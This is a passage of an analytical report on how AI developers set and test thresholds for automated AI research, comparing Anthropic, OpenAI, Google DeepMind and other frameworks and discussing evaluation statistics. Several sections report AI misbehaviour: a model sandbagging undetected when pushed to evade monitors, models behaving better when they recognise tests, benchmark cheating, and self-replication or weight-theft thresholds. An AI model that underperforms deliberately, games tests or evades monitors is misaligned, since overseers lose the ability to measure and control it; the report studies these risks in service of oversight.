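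A model kept from customers could still speed up research inside the company that built it. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses an unreleased Anthropic system, Model 2, that scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% and 50.3% for two other models. One possible reason he gives for holding it back is that it was specialised for internal work. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that substantial automation could take place inside companies without outsiders knowing, so a tier that applies only at release would miss it.

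When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run it, and the developer can't monitor it or take it back. Most of the ladder's responses stop working. For instance, a rule that people must approve large training runs binds only those who choose to follow it. The number of chips still limits what each user can do, so a hobbyist with one computer gets far less research out of a step 3 model than a rival company or a government does.

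The ladder doesn't capture one benefit of release, which is that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. Chan, Winter and colleagues observe that an intelligence explosion inside one company or state might erode those checks. This is a reasonable argument for releasing weaker models, and for sharing access to stronger ones under supervision. But a developer can widen access later and can't undo a release, so it should judge a model by the step it might reach after a year of better software and further training by other people. A model at step 2 today might be at step 3 by then, with none of the safeguards that step 3 requires.

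## The tiers AI companies have published

Company frameworks have fewer steps than the illustrative ladder. Most developers set one or two thresholds for AI research, and some set none. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most detailed thresholds. All three began with a threshold for models that could survive or copy themselves without help, and later replaced it with thresholds for research ability.

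As far as public documents show, the versions in force in December 2026 are Anthropic's version 3.4, from July 2026; OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company is rewriting; and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, with additions reported in April 2026.

### Anthropic's Safety Levels

Anthropic's first policy, published on 19 September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much more useful than a search engine. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

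A model could reach ASL-3 either by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing early signs that it could replicate itself. The condition for replication was an overall success rate of 50% on a published list of tasks testing basic skills for gathering resources and surviving in the real world. A model also met this condition if it could reach 50% after further work, such as fine-tuning or adding better tools, that cost less than 1% as much as its training. The tasks assumed that nobody would try to stop the model, so passing would have been an early sign that it could replicate, well short of proof that it could escape.

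An ASL-3 model needed security that would probably defeat criminals and other non-state attackers and make theft expensive even for a state. Anthropic would release the model only if experts had tried hard to get its help in causing a catastrophe and failed. If the company's models became too capable for its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release. It would not accept a rival's dangerous model as an excuse for an equally dangerous Claude.

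This tier had a described level, a test, a safety buffer and a consequence, but most of it lasted only a year. In version 2.0, published in October 2024, Anthropic decided that the replication abilities it had described didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards. It turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, and added a threshold for AI research. It also stopped naming its tests in advance, and committed instead to making a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds.

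In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the autonomy tests listed in the policy with ones it considered stronger, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal revision first. The company also dropped its fixed buffer because it couldn't confidently predict how much a model's abilities would grow with scale.

From the same version on, "ASL" meant only the safeguards around a model, whereas before it could also mean the model itself. When a model crosses a capability threshold, that threshold determines which ASL safeguards the model needs.

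Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 31 March 2025, split the research threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute.

AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, despite its number. It also required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" setting out the main risks from a model that pursued its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. AI R&D-5 required an affirmative case too, and at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to prevent theft by states.

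Anthropic used an easier test to rule out both thresholds. It checked whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If the model could, the company would start testing for the thresholds themselves and aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. If Anthropic then couldn't show that the model was below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

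On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the entry-level threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the threshold.

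Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and continued to report on sabotage, which limited the practical loss. But its policy no longer has a threshold for when AI can replace a junior researcher, and the company removed that threshold just as it was finding it hard to say that its models were below it.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic still cited that version in September, in the system card (the safety document published with a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

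The research threshold in this version covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for up to $5 billion a year would qualify.

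The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, as long as automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This condition concerns the pace of progress, not the ability of a particular model. Anthropic could therefore declare the threshold met in November without applying it to its newest released model, and Zinner points out that the two positions are compatible.

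Replacing the whole research staff is a far higher bar than replacing one beginner. Anthropic accepts that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards, but version 3.4 has none for research. It does have an earlier trigger for sabotage, which applies when a company relies heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly do lasting damage, whether or not they can replace any staff.

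For each threshold, Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to apply itself and those it thinks every frontier developer should apply. For automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, a level meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also thinks developers should be able to rule out catastrophes caused by malicious employees, including the chief executive, or by dangerous goals in the models. Because AI may by then be doing much of the risk analysis, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether a model has tampered with the evidence.

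Anthropic's own plan is less demanding than its recommendations to the industry. The company will do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, systematically assess its models' behaviour, and publish regular Risk Reports. It doesn't promise to reach RAND's level 4, or to stop if it falls short. The 2025 policy required security against theft by states at AI R&D-5, but for a similar level of acceleration Anthropic now presents it as a recommendation to the industry.

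Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The worry is reasonable, but acting on it reverses Anthropic's 2023 position, when it refused to use rivals' models as an excuse for its own. The company can now argue that a model adds little to the risk that other companies already create. If that argument is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report.

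Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has a model above the research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. I don't expect these promises to force a delay very often, though the company can still pause for other reasons.

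Regardless of what rivals do, Anthropic must get an external review when a Risk Report covers a model above the research threshold and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers can have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly unredacted version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

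*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It leaves open whether the rewritten policy will do more good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. They might adopt Risk Reports of their own or use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Risk Reports also still rest largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

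Anthropic has finished part of its plan. It had launched its security research projects by April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. It compared the system with outside bug bounty participants who were trying to get past its biological weapons filters. This work is useful but gives little evidence of how well Anthropic could protect a model that does AI research.

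Anthropic still uses the Safety Levels to name safeguards already in use, such as its ASL-3 protections. It no longer plans to list controls for each higher level, because it found such lists too rigid. It prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. An argument can cover threats that nobody foresaw when the policy was written, but competent people can disagree about whether it is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and would like third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers.

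The results can also be hard to act on. In September, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The policy does not tie a particular safeguard to either rating.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version published in December 2023, had four levels for "model autonomy". A Low model could take some actions alone but couldn't reliably combine them to do something like rent and manage a server. A Medium model could do that in a controlled setting, or find and buy a product online. A High model could carry out new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a company's working code that would be a significant step toward improving itself.

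A model would have been rated Critical if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, get its own weights past current security, or do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double compute efficiency. These abilities call for different safeguards, as the Operator and the Specialist do, but a Critical rating would not have shown which of them a model had.

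OpenAI would release a model only if it rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing it only if it rated High or below. It rated o1 Low for autonomy in 2024. In January 2025, o3-mini became its first model to reach Medium in that category.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the autonomy category with one called "AI self-improvement" and moved self-replication to a list of subjects for further research. A model now counts as High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then meet its High security standard, which mainly guards against theft.

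OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can fully automate AI research. A model would meet this threshold if it were a superhuman research agent, or if it led to a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, with the faster pace lasting several months. OpenAI committed to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

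High and Critical are far apart. OpenAI's progress could triple in speed without meeting the Critical condition on pace. That condition could also be confirmed only late. OpenAI's example of a fifth of the 2024 time is four weeks, so if the "several months" that the pace has to last means three, the company would have produced about three new generations before the evidence was complete. A superhuman research agent would be an earlier sign, but the framework has no fixed test for one.

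High is also hard to define precisely, because it depends on what counts as a very capable assistant. In February 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex was below High for self-improvement. OpenAI's researchers have used agents much more since then, according to its September figures. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which is more help than most mid-career engineers need. It would be defensible to judge either that High has been reached or that it hasn't.

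OpenAI's best-known rating of 2026 was for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the company rated its Astra model Critical in that category, the first time it had placed any model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI rates each category separately, so this rating doesn't make Astra Critical for self-improvement.

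OpenAI's top tier, Critical, affected the company's decisions as Astra approached it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and suspended much of its work on Astra until it could meet a tougher security standard. Tiers are supposed to settle safeguards in advance, but the 2025 framework had left those for Critical to be specified later, and OpenAI was still strengthening them as the model arrived.

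OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, attributes the stronger safeguards to Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in September.

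On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, use inside the company, and use outside it. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes training environments with no internet connection and monitors that automatically stop the work if a model gets online. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These stages depend on where a model is in its development, so they complement capability levels but don't replace them.

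### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set one for autonomy, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. It also set two for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could significantly speed up research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the higher one if it could automate all AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

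Google dropped the autonomy level in February 2025 and rewrote the research levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster, for example twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

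The automation level depends on what a model can do, while the acceleration level depends on how it is used. A highly capable research model that Google didn't let its own researchers use could reach the automation level but not the acceleration level, so the acceleration level is a poor guide to how well Google should protect a new model's weights.

The phrase "any team" is also ambiguous, because it could mean at least one team or every team. If agents could replace the people who maintain Google's training data but not those who design new architectures, the model would have reached the automation level on the first reading but be well below it on the second. The second, stricter reading is close to Anthropic's substitution threshold, except that Anthropic allows the models to cost five times as much as the people.

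For the acceleration level, Google recommends security at about RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop organised criminals and malicious insiders. It recommends level 4 for the automation level. In 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such models, which frameworks that apply only at release do not cover. It sets the alert thresholds in its early warning tests below the critical levels so that it has time to prepare a response. In April 2026, Google reportedly added another set of thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels.

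Google found in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither research level. That rating is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about Google's newer models. It is even weaker evidence about acceleration, which depends on how much Google's researchers have come to rely on AI since then.

### Other developers

Amazon's framework of February 2025 has a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon won't deploy a model above that threshold without appropriate safeguards. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, treats AI research as part of a broader category called advanced autonomy, with four levels from low to critical. Microsoft will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

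In July 2024, Magic, a small company that builds coding models, chose a trigger that was much easier to test. If a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Magic would begin full testing for dangerous abilities, including automated AI research. The benchmark works as an early warning because anyone can run it in a day. However, the threshold soon became outdated, as leading models had passed it by 2025.

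Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's framework of August 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control. Neither sets a threshold for AI research. For loss of control, xAI relies partly on an honesty test, in which a model must lie less than half the time. The test measures what a model tends to do, so a very capable research model could pass it easily.

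In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, published a framework in July 2025 with two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" is a level of risk that developers should not accept. The laboratory's accompanying tests covered risks including self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by autonomous systems, and no model crossed a red line.

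The table gives the conditions and consequences in shortened form.

| Company and date | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 (replaced) | ASL-3: 50% success on a list of replication tasks | Security against non-state attackers; expert testing before release; pause if safeguards aren't ready |
| Anthropic, March 2025 (replaced) | AI R&D-4: fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case on misaligned goals |
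| Anthropic, March 2025 (replaced) | AI R&D-5: dramatically accelerates effective scaling | At least ASL-4 security and an affirmative case |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (in force) | Could substitute for all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles largely because of automation | Security research, full logging, behaviour tests and Risk Reports; external review if a report is heavily redacted; delay only in stated competitive situations |
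| OpenAI, December 2023 (replaced) | High autonomy: does novel machine-learning tasks that are a significant step toward self-improvement | No release unless safeguards lower the rating to Medium |
| OpenAI, December 2023 (replaced) | Critical autonomy: survives and replicates in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research alone | No further development unless safeguards lower the rating to High |
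| OpenAI, April 2025 (under revision) | High self-improvement: like a mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher | High security standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (under revision) | Critical self-improvement: superhuman research agent, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 (replaced) | Autonomy: acquires resources and runs copies of itself on rented hardware | A response plan covering security and deployment |
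| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (additions reported in April 2026) | Acceleration: use of the model has substantially sped up progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Security at about RAND level 3; safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (additions reported in April 2026) | Automation: replaces any AI research team at comparable cost | Security at about RAND level 4; the same safety review |
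| Amazon, February 2025 | Fully automates the development of frontier models that pose severe risks | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | High or critical advanced autonomy, which includes AI research | Added safeguards; pause if the risk can't be sufficiently reduced |
| Magic, July 2024 | More than 50% on LiveCodeBench | Full tests for dangerous abilities, including AI research |
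| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Yellow and red lines for several dangers, with tests that include uncontrolled AI research | Stronger safeguards past a yellow line; risk past a red line is unacceptable |
| Meta, February 2025; xAI, August 2025 | No threshold for AI research | None |

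## What tests can show about a model's level

Companies rarely test a research threshold directly. To find out whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, a company would have to give it the job for several months and count how often colleagues stepped in. It takes much less effort to give the model a task easier than the job and see whether it fails.

Any system that could do an entry-level AI researcher's job could also fix a crashed training run. If a model can't, it can't replace the researcher, and the company has shown that it is below the threshold. A model that does fix the run may still be well below the threshold, since many systems that can fix a crash couldn't do the rest of the job, but the company needs a harder task to show this.

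The argument fails if the job doesn't require the task. A model that misreads graphs might fail a test that requires judging a training run from a plot of its progress, but on the job it could load the underlying numbers. The argument also fails if the model could have done better on the test than it did.

### How much twenty failures prove

If a model's true success rate on a type of task is *p*, the chance that it fails all of 20 such tasks is (1 − *p*)^20, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. So a company whose model fails all 20 can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%. A model that succeeds one time in seven can still be useful to someone who runs it many times and checks its work.

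A single success among the 20 tasks would raise the limit from 14% to about 22%. The company would need about 300 tasks with no successes to lower the limit to 1%. Running that many is practical for ten-minute coding problems, but for tasks that take a skilled person a week, measuring the human times alone would take nearly six years of work.

These figures also hold only if the tasks are independent. If the 20 tasks are minor variations on four problems, the company has closer to four results than 20, and four failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 53%.

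Chance can also affect whether a model scores above or below a cut-off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 78.05% on 41 real problems from the company's research experiments, which is below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability in self-improvement. The score corresponds to 32 of the 41 problems. If these are a random sample of similar problems, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's true rate runs from about 63% to 88%. If the cut-off were 85%, for example, Astra's true rate could be above it even though its score was below.

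### From public benchmarks to companies' own research tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. Several early benchmarks tested research engineering. RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on seven problems under a time limit. MLE-bench tested agents on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model from a dataset. PaperBench required agents to reproduce published machine-learning papers. CORE-Bench, an easier test of the same kind, supplied a paper's code and data and required the agent to get the same results.

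These benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest. According to Anthropic, models scored about 20% on CORE-Bench in 2024 and close to the maximum fifteen months later. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which agents beat human experts at research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model.

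OpenAI still used a 10-task version of PaperBench and a 30-task version of MLE-bench for GPT-5.2-Codex. For GPT-5.5, it used Monorepo-Bench, MLE-bench and the debugging test it later used for Astra. It introduced a new suite with GPT-5.6 because models were close to saturating Monorepo-Bench and another test turned out to contain problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. The table shows the suite as OpenAI used it for Astra.

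| Test | What the agent has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days | Share of problems solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed against a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip | Share of the baseline training time saved |
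| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model on a chosen benchmark within five hours | 0 for no improvement, 1 for matching a reference version of the model |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 competition problems, some of them from 2025 and 2026 | Rank among strong reference solutions |

The best human solution to the NanoGPT task scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. Astra did better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show that Astra can design and operate a frontier-scale training run.

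The debugging test is probably the most useful of the five for choosing a tier, because its problems came up in the company's research. But for most of these problems, someone had already noticed that something was wrong and later found the answer. Six tasks are closer to ordinary research, because the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for.

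The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's research suite, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement. Sol also carried out post-training for Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly loose prompt. An OpenAI researcher said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. This demonstration is more realistic than a benchmark, but one success doesn't show how often the method works. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention the demonstration.

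Anthropic gives each new model the same task: take code that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Because the score isn't capped at 100%, the test can still show differences between models after they outperform people.

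But Anthropic points out that the 52-fold gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have usually tuned a frontier company's training code already, so Claude would speed up real training by much less. The growth from 3-fold to 52-fold on identical code is better evidence of progress than either number alone.

Anthropic has also tried to test judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51%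 to 64% therefore shows that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

### Research without a fixed score

Most of these tests give the agent a goal and a measure of success. A researcher also has to decide what evidence would answer a question, and notice when an approach isn't working.

Some developers test this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But peer review is noisy. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has about an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

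Kirgis and colleagues instead used questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data fed to a particular kind of model. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics chips for experiments.

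The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' initial ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

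Two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, so the count alone rules out very little. The reasons for the failures are better evidence. When the team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same problems appeared. That agent mismanaged its budget in a different way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

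Writing a good conference paper is also harder than the work some thresholds describe, so a model that fails at it may still meet those thresholds. Many entry-level researchers couldn't produce an accepted NeurIPS paper in six days either. The results are evidence that these models couldn't replace a whole research staff, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't replace a junior research engineer, whose work is more like what the agents did well.

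The researchers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models have come out since, so the study should be repeated before anyone uses it to assign a current model to a level.

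### Trials with human developers

Some thresholds, such as OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, depend on how much a model helps people, which a test of the model working alone can't measure. The most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose when people may use AI.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial for METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. AI actually made the tasks take 19% longer.

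The slowdown result is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Fewer than half had used the main coding tool before. They also had an average of five years' experience on their projects, so they needed less help than most people would. Their misjudgement is more worrying, because they had just done the work themselves and still thought AI had sped them up.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

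METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Some participants found it hard to report their time because they worked on other things while an agent ran.

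A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, saving 26% of the total time. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial shows a saving of only 10%.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Part of the difference comes from work that people would have skipped without AI. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, although the chart hardly matters to the project.

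Value is the better measure for a research threshold, but it is harder to estimate. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

Respondents estimated their gain in March 2025 at about 1.3 times, close to when the trial measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. As of May 2026, the only study METR knew of that had compared felt and measured gains in the same people was its own 2025 trial. The gap between felt and measured gains in that trial can't be assumed to hold for every later survey, because the tools and people's experience with them have changed.

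### What makes a score misleading

When a company is trying to show that a model is below a threshold, the most dangerous errors make the model look weaker than it is. Weak elicitation is one cause. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use their agent software effectively, and that Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers without extended reasoning. A software fault also forced 14 restarts in one of their main runs, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. On the full PostTrainBench, testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Someone who steals a model may have months to find better settings than the evaluators found.

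Broken tasks have a similar effect. If a tenth of the tasks in a test are impossible, a perfect model scores 90% and cannot reach a 95% cut-off.

A model could also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. It might do this if it predicted that a high score would lead to restrictions or more training. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag, and OpenAI found that it broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But failure at an easy task is no longer enough to show that a model is below a threshold. The company also needs evidence that the model performed as well as it could, such as a review of its reasoning and actions, or results from ordinary work that agree with the test.

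METR says that AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result. This mainly affects tests of how a model tends to behave, but METR warns that capable models may also adjust their performance on other tests. More realistic tests might help, though METR isn't sure that tests can be made realistic enough.

Cheating usually makes a model look stronger. METR's difficulty in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was one case. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own system card also reports cheating by the model. On PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI gives zero to any attempt that an AI judge classes as cheating. This removes the reward for cheating, but it can understate the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly.

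Clean tasks can also make a model look stronger than it is, even if it follows all the rules, because a method that raises the score may not work elsewhere. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

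When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how far the model's abilities exceed it, and adding more tasks of the same difficulty doesn't help. This problem, called saturation, is why METR's recent time horizons were so uncertain.

### Early warnings and safety margins

An early warning threshold, like the alert levels Google sets below its critical ones, gives a company time to act. The gap between this threshold and the dangerous level should depend on how fast models improve, how often the company tests them, how long it needs to prepare safeguards, and how much a test score may understate what a model can do.

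Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do 80% of the tasks in a test, and scores rise by 5 percentage points a month. The company tests every two months and needs four months to prepare its safeguards. A model could pass the warning threshold just after a test, so the company has to allow for six months of progress, or 30 points. If weak elicitation could also make scores 10 points too low, the warning threshold should be 40%.

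If AI research then doubles the pace of progress to 10 points a month, six months of progress amounts to 60 points, and the warning threshold must fall to 10%. A margin that was large enough at the old pace is therefore too small just when the acceleration it was meant to catch begins. Testing more often saves the company at most two months, while preparing the safeguards in advance saves up to four.

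A wide margin produces false alarms, which can delay a launch, slow research (including safety research) and make staff take the next alarm less seriously. A missed crossing can leave a dangerous model's weights poorly protected, or let agents change training code with too little review. The company can correct a false alarm by testing further, but it can't recover weights once they are stolen.

If missing a crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should respond once the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. But about 19 of every 20 alarms raised right at that cutoff will be false, and few companies would keep to such a rule if every alarm stopped a launch. It makes more sense to start with less burdensome responses, such as further tests and fuller logs of what agents do, and add more burdensome safeguards as the evidence gets stronger.

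Once a model passes every task that is easier than the threshold, the company has no simple way to show that the model is still below it. The company can treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required, or build harder tests. Building them takes time, and the company needs safeguards in the meantime because the model may already have crossed it.

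## How Anthropic's research threshold was judged in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were well short of being able to automate research. In November, it announced that it had met its research threshold. Between those dates, METR reviewed the company's reasoning twice and spent 11 weeks examining its internal data. The case is an example of a company applying a research tier to its own models when it has a reason to prefer one answer.

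### The February claim and the staff survey

Anthropic's February Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, it couldn't automate AI research as a whole. The company treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

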